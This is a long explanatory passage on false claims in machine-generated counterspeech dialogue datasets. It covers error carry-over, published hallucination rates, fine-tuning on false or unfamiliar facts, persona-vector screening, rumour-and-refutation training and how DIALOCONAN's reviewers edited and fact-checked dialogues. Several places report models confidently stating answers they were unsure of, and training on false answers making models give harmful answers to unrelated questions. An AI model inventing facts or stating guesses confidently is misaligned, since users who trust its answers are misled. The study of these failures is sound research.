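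Thinking does not necessarily solve the problem for facts. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 still repeated 12.5% of its wrong references in thinking mode. This may be because a model can redo a faulty step by reasoning but cannot work out a citation it has not learned.

In medical conversations, models are much more likely to give a wrong answer right after another wrong answer. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. For the four other models, the rates were 35–44% after a wrong answer and 8–22% after a correct one.

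Some of this gap would appear even if no error carried over. Suppose a fifth of patients have difficult cases, in which a model errs 40% of the time, and the rest have easy ones, in which it errs 5% of the time, regardless of its earlier answers. The model would then be wrong about 28% of the time after a wrong answer and 10% after a correct one, because a wrong answer is a sign of a difficult case. The gap for GPT-5 is wider, but a sharper division between easy and difficult cases could produce it.

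*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) examines conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using GPT-4o to classify the cause of each error. GPT-4o attributed at least 70% of the errors, and up to about 90% in some cases, to earlier responses from the model in the conversation. These are one model's judgments about why another failed, and the conversations were not specifically about facts.

*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023), an older study, gives a much lower share. Crowd workers labelled GPT-2's replies in chats about films, books, music and sport. Depending on how the model picked words, 21–37% of replies contained a name or other detail that the supplied database did not support. Only about 4% of all replies had an error that the workers linked to an earlier one. The two results come from different models and tasks, but above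 all they are shares of different things. The 4% is a share of all replies, while GPT-4o was given only conversations that had already failed.

Researchers often use "snowballing" to mean carrying over an error, but the two are different. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which deals with dialogues about images, defines snowballing as an expected error that grows from each turn to the next. If the counterspeaker in the forum exchange had repeated the 94% figure in the sixth turn, the error would have carried over. If the counterspeaker had then used the figure to calculate how many cars the town's refugees own, the error would have started to grow.

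### Accepting a partner's false premise

A speaker can also adopt the other speaker's error. The poster's rumour about free cars is false by design. If the counterspeaker replied that the council bought only a handful of cars last year, they would be accepting the rumour and adding an invented number.

*HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions designed to provoke hallucinations, includes questions with false premises, and every model tested hallucinated on some of them. Each question stood alone, however. In a dialogue, the added context may help a model detect the false premise or make the premise seem settled.

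Models do not accept every false premise. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known and others made up. For example, they asked which gallery represents a nonexistent painting. The models abstained more often on the made-up items than on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one may leave just enough to make a guess worthwhile. This would fit the familiarity signal that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude.

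This result is not reassuring for counterspeech. Rumours are usually about real councils, agencies and groups of people, so much of their content will be familiar to a model. The models also abstained less often in long, open-ended answers than in these short ones, and generated dialogue is closer to the long answers.

### When one model writes both speakers

A person talking to a chatbot may recognize a false claim and object, but in a generated dialogue any objection also has to come from a model. If the same model writes both sides and has not learned the true figure, neither speaker can supply it. The poster in the forum exchange answers the Eurostat claim by calling statistics worthless, which suits the character but does not refute the number. If the poster asked for a source instead, the counterspeaker might cite a report that does not exist.

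HalluHard has a similar weakness, although separate models write the questions and the answers. In the legal conversations, the model playing the user was told to write a natural follow-up that builds on the discussion and shows genuine interest. It was not told to challenge anything. If the first answer invents a court case, the follow-up may treat the case as real, and the next answer must then deal with a false premise from the conversation itself. This may be another reason the rate rose over successive turns.

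Asking one model to write the scene as its author does not keep the speakers' knowledge separate. Zhang compared models playing a character with models writing the same character's line as the scene's author, and the second group leaked nearly as much knowledge the character should not have had. The leak stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. Dataset makers can do something similar by giving each speaker a separate session and separate notes. The poster could not then quote the counterspeaker's documents before the counterspeaker mentioned them.

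Separate sessions do not supply missing facts, though, because two copies of one model have the same gaps in knowledge. A partner with a search engine, or one built on a different model, might catch more errors. None of these experiments compared the same dialogue with and without a partner that objects, so it is unclear how many errors such a partner would prevent.

Correcting an error in a dialogue may take more than one edit. A reviewer who deletes the 94% figure from the fourth turn also has to reread the fifth, because the poster's complaint about statistics now has nothing to refer to.

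## How often generated dialogues contain false claims, and what training on them does

Published hallucination rates for conversations range from under 1% to about 41%, which is too wide to be much help in deciding how much of a dataset to review. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, and few of the rates are for dialogues written entirely by a model. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, estimated a hallucination rate for generated conversations between students and a study-abroad advisor. Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DiaSynth*, used automatic measures to score generated dialogues on many subjects.

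Most other figures come from models answering people or test questions. Their sources include the chats that Ren and colleagues labelled, the HalluHard test, and the tests described in OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), whose results the website Aigazine reported. A system card is a company's account of how it tested a new model.

| Source | Model and text | Unit | What counts as an error | Who judged | Result |
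|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 25 chatbots talking to people in 2023 | Dialogue with two answers | At least one answer that is incorrect or inconsistent with the conversation or request | People | 40.8% (163 of 400) |
| Ren and colleagues | Same chats | Answer | Incorrect or inconsistent, as above | People | 31.4% (251 of 800) |
| Ren and colleagues | Same chats | Answer | Conflict with facts about the world | People | 19.6% (157 of 800) |
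| Hosen | Gemini 1.0 Pro, generated advice dialogues | Answer | Clearly false or fabricated claim | One automatic judge, using outside sources | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Hosen | Same dialogues | Answer | Less certain errors count too | Same judge | 40% (16 of 40) |
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-4o, generated dialogues | Dialogue and its summary | ChainPoll score, where lower is better | Automatic | 0.12–0.18 (not an error rate) |
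| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking, prompts modelled on ChatGPT use | Claim | Incorrect claim | A model with web access | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | Same prompts | Response | At least one major error | Same model | 5.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 in thinking mode with search, HalluHard questions | Cited claim | Source does not exist as cited or does not fully support the claim | A program with web search | 38.2% |

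To build the DiaSynth datasets, Suresh and colleagues split 16 broad topics into six subtopics each and had pairs of made-up personas discuss every subtopic. Using four models and two sets of example dialogues, they produced eight datasets of 1,035 to 1,410 dialogues each. They then used two tools to check for hallucinations, comparing the dialogues with summaries. SelfCheckGPT measures how well several outputs agree with one another, and ChainPoll repeatedly asks a model to reason about whether a text contains a hallucination. The researchers conclude from the SelfCheckGPT results that hallucination levels are "at worst around 25%", but this figure is a score rather than a rate.

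That figure does not measure the share of dialogues or claims that are false, because if a model writes the invented 94% into a dialogue and repeats it in the summary, the two texts agree perfectly. Suresh and colleagues also count repeated content as hallucination, although repetition does not make a claim false. The tools also agree poorly with each other. Among the dialogues modelled on one of the two example sets, Llama 3 had the worst ChainPoll score of the four models but the best consistency score.

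### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is now a year old, and tests of later models do not show a steady fall in invented facts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis but 15th on the firm's "non-hallucination rate". That rate is based on how often a model answers incorrectly instead of refusing or admitting ignorance.

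Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 also shows the trade-off between guessing and abstaining. On factual questions without search, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. When testing Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. All of these results come from asking a model questions, so they don't measure the error rate in generated dialogue.

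Such scores may also come from different settings than a dataset maker would use. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave each score as the highest the model reached at any effort setting. Someone generating thousands of dialogues has a reason to choose a cheaper setting, and might well see more errors. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

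### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The table lists GPT-5.2 at 0.8%, 5.8% and 38.2%. OpenAI's figure rises from 0.8% to 5.8% when it counts responses instead of claims, which is about the increase that seven or eight independent claims per response would produce. The 38.2% reflects HalluHard's harder questions and its strict test of citations. Newer models are probably more accurate than the chatbots of 2023, but the difference between 0.8% and 31.4% does not measure the improvement.

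The rate also depends on the subject. In the chats that Ren and colleagues labelled, it was 60% both for mathematics and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars. They left out requests for stories and code because these are hard to judge objectively, and they picked the dialogues nearest the center of each topic group. Their sample therefore represents typical factual requests reasonably well, but it excludes the mixture of fiction and fact that makes up most generated dialogue.

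Human labels are not entirely reliable either. Three people labelled the first 200 dialogues with a kappa of 0.591, which is usually described as moderate agreement, and one of them then labelled the other 200 alone. Automatic judges also make errors.

Some collections contain many hallucinations by design. HaluEval, for instance, includes plausible but incorrect answers that ChatGPT was told to write. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that 96% of the training examples in another collection, PsiloQA, contain hallucinations. A detector trained on PsiloQA overestimated hallucination rates in other data, while one trained on a collection with few hallucinations underestimated them. Hallucination rates in collections like HaluEval and PsiloQA depend on how the collections were built, so they cannot be used to estimate a model's ordinary error rate.

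Hosen's rows contain the only estimate of how often generated dialogues have factual errors. The estimate is based on an old, fairly weak model and a sample of 40 answers, so it is a poor guide to what a 2026 model would produce. The rows also include evidence about what happened to a model trained on the dialogues.

### A model trained on unchecked dialogues

Hosen generated 2,676 conversations in 2024 by filling question templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. Some of the questions made no sense, such as one about a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such program. Five scripts then checked the conversations for format, duplicates, repetition, balance of topics and length, but no step checked whether the advice was true. Every conversation passed the format check, and the scripts found no duplicates.

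Hosen later drew 40 of the advisor's answers at random and gave them to an automatic judge, a Claude model, which tied each contested claim to an outside source. The judge found a clear factual error in 11 of the 40 (27.5%, with a 95% interval of 16 to 43%). By a looser standard, 16 had an error (40%, interval 26 to 55%). Typical errors were invented minimum test scores and statistics attributed to real organizations. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, so the true rate could lie outside these intervals, which account only for sampling error.

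The error rate per dialogue is probably higher than the rate per answer, since each dialogue has about 2.6 advisor answers. If 27.5% of answers contain errors and the errors are independent, about 57% of dialogues would have at least one. The share would be somewhat lower if errors cluster.

Hosen used 2,274 of the conversations to fine-tune, or further train, Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. On 50 questions held back from training, the fine-tuned model's answers resembled Gemini's more closely than the original model's did, on all three similarity measures Hosen tried. But an automatic judge, which was not told which model had written each answer, rated the original model's answer better on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's better on nine, with 18 ties.

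The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions and scored the original higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against government, university and official program pages, and found four questions on which the fine-tuned model made a confident factual error and the original did not. The original declined or hedged on only two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model on one, so the original had not simply avoided answering.

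Hosen then searched the training conversations for answers on the same four topics and checked those against the same kind of sources:

| Error by the fine-tuned model | Error in the training conversations |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can use Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months (in general they are not eligible at all) |
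| Stanford offers a Bachelor of Medicine | Entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford", a label that the template produced |
| Named scholarships for Brazilian students in Bangladesh, which do not appear to exist | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazil (which is not in the Commonwealth) |
| Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Requirements for the nonexistent data science degree there |

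These are matches between kinds of error, and some are closer than others. The Medicare match is convincing because both answers rest on the same false premise, that a period of residence makes students eligible. The Harvard match is much looser. When a quarter or more of the answers in a collection contain errors, a search for a similar mistake on a given topic will often find one.

Hosen claims only that the data is sufficient to explain the errors, and says a proper test would compare them with results on questions whose nearest training answers are correct. If the fine-tuned model did just as badly on those questions, false claims in the data could not be the main explanation.

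### Facts that are true but unfamiliar

A plausible alternative explanation is that fine-tuning can cause errors even when every fact in the data is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on questions and correct answers from the database Wikidata. They first sorted the questions by whether the model already knew the answer. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping its size fixed.

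The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and those facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them and had become worse at answering other questions. A simple formula fits the results well:

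accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned from the training data, divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the data is known and half unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. In the most extreme case, after 50 passes through unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts.

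One proposed reason is that the model learns a way of answering along with the facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in unfamiliar training examples. If those answers were confident and specific, the model would tend to answer the same way even when it had no basis for doing so.

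Checking facts before release cannot prevent this, because the facts are correct. Dataset makers also cannot filter out unfamiliar facts in advance, because which facts are unfamiliar depends on the model being trained. Whoever trains the model can filter the data for it or stop training early, both of which worked for Gekhman and colleagues. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines another method, self-distillation, which uses a copy of the model saved after the first pass as a teacher for the rest of training.

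Hosen's model was trained for only three passes over its data, fewer than it took for the harm to appear in the Google experiments. This is slight evidence that the false claims mattered more than the unfamiliar ones, but the models, datasets and training settings differed too much for a direct comparison.

### Flagging false data from inside a model

Researchers working with Anthropic proposed in 2025 that a model's internal activity could be used to find suspicious data before training, using what they called "persona vectors". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to exhibit a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in its activity to get a direction, or vector, associated with that trait. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To screen a dataset, they ran the training examples through the model and measured how far its activity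 lay along each vector. A high value on the hallucination vector was a warning that training on the data might make the model invent more facts.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested such a screen on data they knew to be false. From Wikipedia's current events pages, they took 12 events for which the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event they generated a set of true answers and two sets of false ones. They produced one false set by instructing the model to state the false outcome and never admit it was false, and the other by describing a world in which the false outcome had really happened. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers.

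Both kinds of false data scored higher than the true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference on hallucination. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the false data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false set, and GPT-4o, asked to score harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Screening dialogues for toxicity is therefore a poor check on whether their facts are true.

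However, the vectors did not predict how much damage the data would do. In these experiments, training on false answers also made the models "misaligned", meaning they gave harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. For 11 of the 12 events, the effect was stronger with the data from direct instructions, although the two kinds of false data had similar scores. In a separate experiment with wrong solutions to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the solutions became more absurd.

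An ordinary dataset with some invented statistics would probably not do the same harm. The harm grew with how strongly the false claims conflicted with what the model had already learned, and a plausible figure for car ownership among refugees is unlikely to conflict with much. For the same reason, the screen may not work on such a dataset. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose facts that the model had already learned, and it is unclear whether the hallucination vector would respond to a false figure when the model has not learned the true one. They also compared each false set with a matching true version, which the makers of a dialogue dataset would not have. If the makers can see the model's internal activity, the method might still help them decide which batches people should read first.

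### Rumours that another speaker refutes

Counterspeech datasets contain rumours on purpose, and a model trained on a rumour and its refutation might learn the rumour anyway. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides evidence close to this case, using Facebook posts that reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

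Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked each model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, and ran the whole procedure three times. Models trained on the false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on the corrected posts and one for models trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts that led to this claim did not mention arson.

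The corrections thus prevented most of the damage, although with 36 answers per group, the difference between three and one could easily be due to chance. A corrected post is also an easier case than a dialogue, where the whole rumour appears before the reply begins.

In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu separately varied the number (24 or 183) and the wording (charges over alleged deliberate fires, or arrests for arson) in the passages. The arrest wording led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of responses with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with 183. With the charges wording, no response made the claim, whichever number the passages gave. So a counterspeaker who replies that "only 24 people were arrested for arson" still repeats the false claim about arrests, and a reviewer who checked only the number would approve the reply.

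A refutation may also fail if it is separated from the claim. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, and in over 80% of cases the models answered that the article had not been retracted. This is only indirect evidence, because the models may never have seen the retraction notices. But people who reuse a dialogue dataset sometimes split it into single turns, and a rumour without its reply is a false statement in the training data.

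One possible safeguard is to train the model on only one speaker's words. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used this technique for a different purpose. They put a claim in a marked block before each training document and trained the model only to predict the document, so that it read the block without learning to write it. Applied to counterspeech, the technique would let a model read the poster's rumour but learn to write only the counterspeaker's replies. The model would still learn to write any invented facts in those replies, so they need particularly careful checking.

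Sutradhar and Roger also studied models trained in the usual way on 10,000 documents that all asserted one false fact. These models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. No released dialogue dataset is likely to repeat one false claim so often, but the result suggests that training on a false claim can affect how a model handles other facts.

### Correcting a model after training

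Further training on clean data does not reliably remove false claims a model has learned, which is one reason to check data before release. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then trained them further on text that left out the affected countries. The further training did not help. In one set of runs, the number of prompts on which the model gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

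Training on the true capitals appeared to work better. Afterwards the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The models' answers were then used in a game, where a fixed rule had to pick a country's capital from eight cards by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. With the corrected models, the rule picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals.

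The damage was less severe when Tian and Rizoiu added false statements to the training text alongside the true ones, instead of replacing the true ones as in that experiment. Accuracy in the game after correction was then 82.7%. Training on a generated dialogue dataset probably resembles this milder case, since most models' pretraining data already includes the true version of common facts. For rare facts, such as a regional statistic, the invented figure may be the only one in the model's training data.

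## Reviewers who edit the dialogue and check its facts

Machine-written dialogues need editing for style and sense, so the people best placed to remove false claims before release are often already reading every line. Several counterspeech datasets, including DIALOCONAN, come from an author-reviewer pipeline, in which a model drafts text and people filter or correct it.

### The author-reviewer pipeline

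The best replies to hate speech come from trained staff and volunteers at non-governmental organisations (NGOs), but few people have this training. Paid online workers can write far more replies, but theirs are simpler. In a sample of 100, 76 only denounced the other person's language. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) sought replies of NGO quality that took less of the experts' time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on hateful messages and NGO operators' replies, then used it to generate 2,700 new message-reply pairs. Five operators approved, edited or discarded a sample of these pairs.

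The operators needed 76 seconds on average to get a usable pair, compared with 480 seconds to write one from scratch in an earlier project. When two non-expert reviewers first picked out the better pairs, the operators' time fell to 49 seconds. However, the non-experts spent about 700 seconds for every pair that passed, and the pairs they agreed on were often generic, such as "This is not true."

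None of these reviewers were told to check facts. They judged whether a reply was suitable, and the non-experts were told to go by intuition and not to overthink. One of GPT-2's replies, to a message about burning the Koran, quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as giving everyone "the right to book his escape from cruelty and oppression". The Declaration contains no such sentence. The reply comes from a random sample of the model's raw output, so it doesn't show that a reviewer would have approved it. Most people would probably reject a quotation this odd, but a more fluent invention could easily seem suitable.

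A year later, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, turned the pipeline into a loop. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 880 pairs by 20 NGO experts. Three student interns with two weeks of training edited the model's new pairs. The researchers then retrained the model on everything collected so far and repeated the process. Over four rounds, the share of pairs the reviewers discarded fell from 62.7% to 39.0%. With four further variations, the dataset reached 5,003 pairs.

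Fanton and colleagues also required reviewers to verify any facts or statistics in a reply, because the model might have hallucinated them. In one published example, the model wrote a sentence about the rise in hate crime that said incidents were "down to 28 percent, since 2014". The reviewer changed this to say that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled since 2014. The new version makes sense, but it gives no country or source, so anyone who wants to confirm it has to check it from scratch.

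A missed error can also do more damage in a loop, where the model trains on the approved pairs. The model may repeat an invented statistic in later rounds, and a reviewer who has seen the figure before may be less likely to question it.

### Three sessions of drafting and editing

DIALOCONAN extends the method from single replies to whole conversations. Two NGO operators with over ten years' experience wrote 222 fictional dialogues of four, six or eight turns between a hateful poster and an NGO operator. The dialogues covered hatred of Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of color and women. Bonaldi and colleagues decided against collecting real conversations because NGO operators usually work undercover, and a malicious user could search for the published text to find their accounts.

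The reviewers were three interns, who first read NGO guidelines on counterspeech and all 222 seed dialogues. Their main task was to make the generated dialogues sound natural while changing as little as possible. In each of three sessions, the researchers generated dialogues, adapted the guidelines and had the reviewers practise on a small set. The researchers then revised the guidelines in response to the reviewers' comments, and the reviewers edited the remaining dialogues in random order.

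The sessions tested 19 ways of drafting a dialogue:

- Session 1 (seven ways): a program joined pairs from the dataset by Fanton and colleagues into longer dialogues, either at random or by matching similar texts or shared keywords. The researchers advised the reviewers to leave the replies alone and to edit the hateful messages so that each followed from the reply before it. The reviewers could also move or delete turns.
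- Session 2 (six ways): a program wrote three paraphrases of each counterspeech turn in existing dialogues. The reviewers picked one and edited it. They could not change the hateful turns, and they could not move or delete anything.
- Session 3 (six ways): language models received an opening hateful message and wrote the rest of the dialogue, one turn at a time. The reviewers could edit, move or delete any turn.

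Session 3 used DialoGPT and T5, in versions smaller than the largest available. Both models date from around 2020 and are far weaker than current chatbots. For example, they sometimes assigned hateful text to the counterspeaker, and the reviewers had to swap the turns. The amount of editing their output needed is therefore a poor guide to how much a 2026 model's output would need.

### Why only session 3 had a fact check

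The instruction to "check the veracity of fact-based statements" appears only in the guidelines for session 3. Bonaldi and colleagues explain that such statements might be hallucinations. In session 1, the replies came from a dataset whose reviewers had already received a similar instruction, and in session 2, the programs only reworded existing replies. Concentrating on newly written text is reasonable because it should contain most of the invented facts.

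GPT-2 had drafted more than four-fifths of the 5,003 pairs that supplied session 1, and nobody was asked to check them again for false claims. Any false claims that the earlier reviewers missed could therefore pass into DIALOCONAN.

Paraphrasing can also change what a sentence claims. In the published example from session 2, a counterspeaker blames crime on violence and poverty, "not race". The paraphrasing program changed this to "not racism", which is a poor reply to a racist, and the reviewer changed it back. A wrong date or percentage would be harder to notice because the sentence would still sound right. The researchers had also asked reviewers to favor paraphrases that had the fewest errors and those that differed most from the original.

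Paraphrases also multiply any mistake in the original. *Counter-narratives datasets to fight hate speech*, by the GitHub user marcoguerini, reports that the makers of CONAN, an earlier dataset, deleted nine pairs that did not meet the required standard. They deleted 36 pairs in total, counting the paraphrases and translations made from those nine.

### HTER and the 0.4 threshold

Bonaldi and colleagues measured the reviewers' work mainly with HTER, or human-targeted translation edit rate:

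HTER = word edits ÷ words in the edited text

The measure comes from machine translation. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) counted the fewest edits needed to turn a program's output into the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words of any length. They divided the count by the average length of existing human translations, so that annotators could not lower the score by writing long corrections. Generated dialogues have no such translations, so the count is divided by the length of the edited text instead.

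A stylistic edit can have a higher HTER than a factual correction. Suppose a reviewer is editing the invented claim from the forum exchange: "Eurostat reported in 2021 that 94% of refugee households own no car." Replacing the 94% with a real figure is one edit in 12 words, which gives an HTER of 0.08. Another reviewer might leave the figure alone and improve the style: "In 2021 Eurostat reported that 94% of refugee households do not own a car." Ignoring punctuation and capitals, this takes one move, two insertions and one replacement. Four edits in 14 words give an HTER of 0.29, more than three times as high, although the false claim is still there.

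The hate-crime example shows the same thing in real data. The edited reply has 25 words and took 11 edits, for an HTER of 0.44. Only four of those edits replaced the wrong statistic, and most of the others fixed the wording.

Researchers often treat an HTER above 0.4 as a sign that correcting a text is about as much work as writing it from scratch. This threshold comes from Turchi, Negri and Federico (2013), in *Coping with the Subjectivity of Human Judgements in MT Quality Estimation*. Specia and Farzindar (2010) had noted earlier, in *Estimating Machine Translation Post-Editing Effort with HTER*, that fixing a bad translation can take as long as translating without a machine, or longer.

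Turchi and colleagues used 1,832 English news sentences that a program had translated into Spanish. For each sentence, they had a translator's correction of the program's output and an independent human translation. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then applied it to the corrected versions. It labelled 438 of these as changed so heavily that they resembled independent translations. The dividing line fell at an HTER of about 0.4, whereas earlier guidelines for translators had put it at 0.7.

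They did not recommend 0.4 as a general rule. Part of their argument was against fixed cutoffs, since a sentence whose first 30% is right may be quicker to fix than one in which half the words are right but scattered. The counterspeech projects borrowed the number from translation, and it may not fit dialogue as well. It also concerns only editing effort, so a fluent dialogue full of invented statistics could have an HTER of zero if the reviewer believed them all.

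### What the editing figures show

These are the results for the three sessions:

| | Session 1: joined pairs | Session 2: paraphrases | Session 3: whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to check facts | No | No | Yes |
| HTER | 0.175 | 0.360 | 0.448 |
| Turns deleted | 12.4% | Not allowed | 40.8% |
| Turns moved | 17.8% | Not allowed | 2.1% |

Bonaldi and colleagues write that every session had an HTER of 0.4 or less, but they report 0.448 for session 3. By their threshold, correcting the average dialogue in that session took about as much work as rewriting it.

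In session 3, the reviewers had to deal with repetition, turns that did not follow from one another, and speakers who switched sides, as well as any false claims, so the higher figure for that session should not be attributed to fact checking. The number of edits was low in session 1 because the reviewers mostly left the replies alone, and it rose in session 2 because they were trying to make the wording more novel.

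Even if the sessions were otherwise alike, HTER could show little about how often reviewers corrected facts. The turns in session 3 average about 20 words, so an HTER of 0.448 means about nine edits per turn, and replacing a wrong percentage takes only one. Correcting a number in every turn would therefore account for only about a ninth of the editing, and the total could easily have been the same if the reviewers had corrected no numbers at all.

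Deletions are just as hard to interpret. When a reviewer deletes a whole dialogue, there is no edited text from which to calculate an HTER, so that measure doesn't reflect any invented facts in the dialogue. The share of deleted turns does include them, but it also includes turns deleted for being dull or out of place.

Session 3 also tested how much the models gained from extra training data. Bonaldi and colleagues trained one set of models on the seed dialogues only, and another on the seed dialogues plus the edited dialogues from session 1:

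| Model | Turns deleted, seed only | Turns deleted, with session 1 | HTER, seed only | HTER, with session 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 50.2% | 16.8% | 0.678 | 0.408 |
| One T5 model writing both speakers | 76.9% | 34.4% | 0.655 | 0.362 |
| Two T5 models, one per speaker | 85.0% | 38.9% | 0.603 | 0.376 |

The extra data helped every model a great deal, which is good evidence that a few hundred seed dialogues were not enough for models of this kind. The improvement doesn't show that the later drafts were more accurate. The reviewers found the T5 dialogues better structured than DialoGPT's but vaguer and more stereotypical. A vague reply contains few facts to get wrong, and a specific reply that needs only light editing may still contain an invented figure.

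HTER also depends on the reviewer. In the translation study, the four annotators' averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.36, although they did not all edit the same sentences. Other annotators then checked these corrections and changed another 0.63 words per sentence. They mostly fixed small slips, such as a wrong tense, that remained because the first group had tended to leave the program's wording in place. A reviewer who skips the fact check will usually make fewer edits than one who does it, so a low HTER can mean either a good draft or a careless review.

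### What is missing from the record

Bonaldi and colleagues do not report how many false claims the reviewers found, or how many remained, in their paper or its appendices. Fanton and colleagues do not report this either. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results whether the reviewers of DIALOCONAN corrected hundreds of invented facts or almost none.

The appendices contain five edited dialogues, two of them from session 3. In those two, neither reviewer corrected an invented statistic or quotation, but both added factual claims. One wrote that Islam has existed in Europe for centuries. The other directed the poster to the part of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives men and women the same rights, a fair description of the document, which GPT-2 had misquoted two years earlier. These additions are true, but reviewers can also misremember facts, and the procedure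 included no second check of what they wrote.

One of the two dialogues still contains a doubtful claim after editing. The poster says that Islam is about murdering infidels, and the counterspeaker replies, "I can assure you that it doesn't happen." Taken literally, this is false, since extremists have killed people they regarded as infidels. The reviewer may have read the reply as a statement about what the religion teaches, or may not have seen it as a factual claim at all. One example can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a false sentence may contain no number, date or name that would prompt someone to look it up.

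People who download the dataset cannot easily reconstruct the checks. Each turn comes with its text, the group under attack, two index numbers, a label for hate speech or counterspeech, and the session it came from. Users can use the session label to separate the dialogues whose reviewers were told to check facts from the others. But the dataset has no field for the claims a reviewer checked, the sources consulted or the verdict. The release also includes dialogues from the reviewers' practice rounds and from exploratory studies, so some of the editing was done before the guidelines were final.

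Finally, a senior NGO expert read a random sample of edited dialogues from each session. The expert raised no critical issues and approved the counterspeech, structure and naturalness of every dialogue in the sample. This is fairly good evidence that the dialogues resemble what an experienced operator would write. The expert might also have noticed mistakes about familiar subjects, such as a common misquotation or a wrong account of a well-known law.

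The expert's review is weak evidence that the facts are right. Bonaldi and colleagues do not report the size of the sample or say that the expert looked anything up, and an expert in answering hate speech would not know every regional statistic. A small sample could also miss invented facts by chance. If one dialogue in ten contained an invented fact, a random sample of 20 would include no such dialogue about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

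### What "check the veracity" leaves open

The published instruction leaves several decisions to each reviewer, and two careful people could make them differently. The reviewers may have received more detailed advice in meetings and practice rounds.

Reviewers first need to know which statements to check. Fanton and colleagues limited the task to facts and statistics in the counterspeaker's reply. The instruction for DIALOCONAN covers "fact-based statements" but does not specify which speaker's. Reviewers presumably knew not to correct the hateful poster's falsehoods, but a poster may also mention a real law or event in passing, and it is less clear whether those details need to be accurate. Broad claims are harder to handle. A reviewer might check that the Refugee Convention dates from 1951 but skip "refugees commit fewer crimes than other people" as opinion, although it is an empirical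 claim that could be true in one country and false in another.

Many of the dialogues refer to "our country" without naming it, which makes it difficult to choose a source. A reviewer could confirm a figure from British data while a later user assumes it applies to Italy. Bonaldi and colleagues warn that laws and statistics vary between countries, which is one of their reasons for doubting that translations of the dataset would work well. The instruction does not specify whether a newspaper report is enough or the reviewer must find the original publication, and the dataset has no place to record which one the reviewer used.

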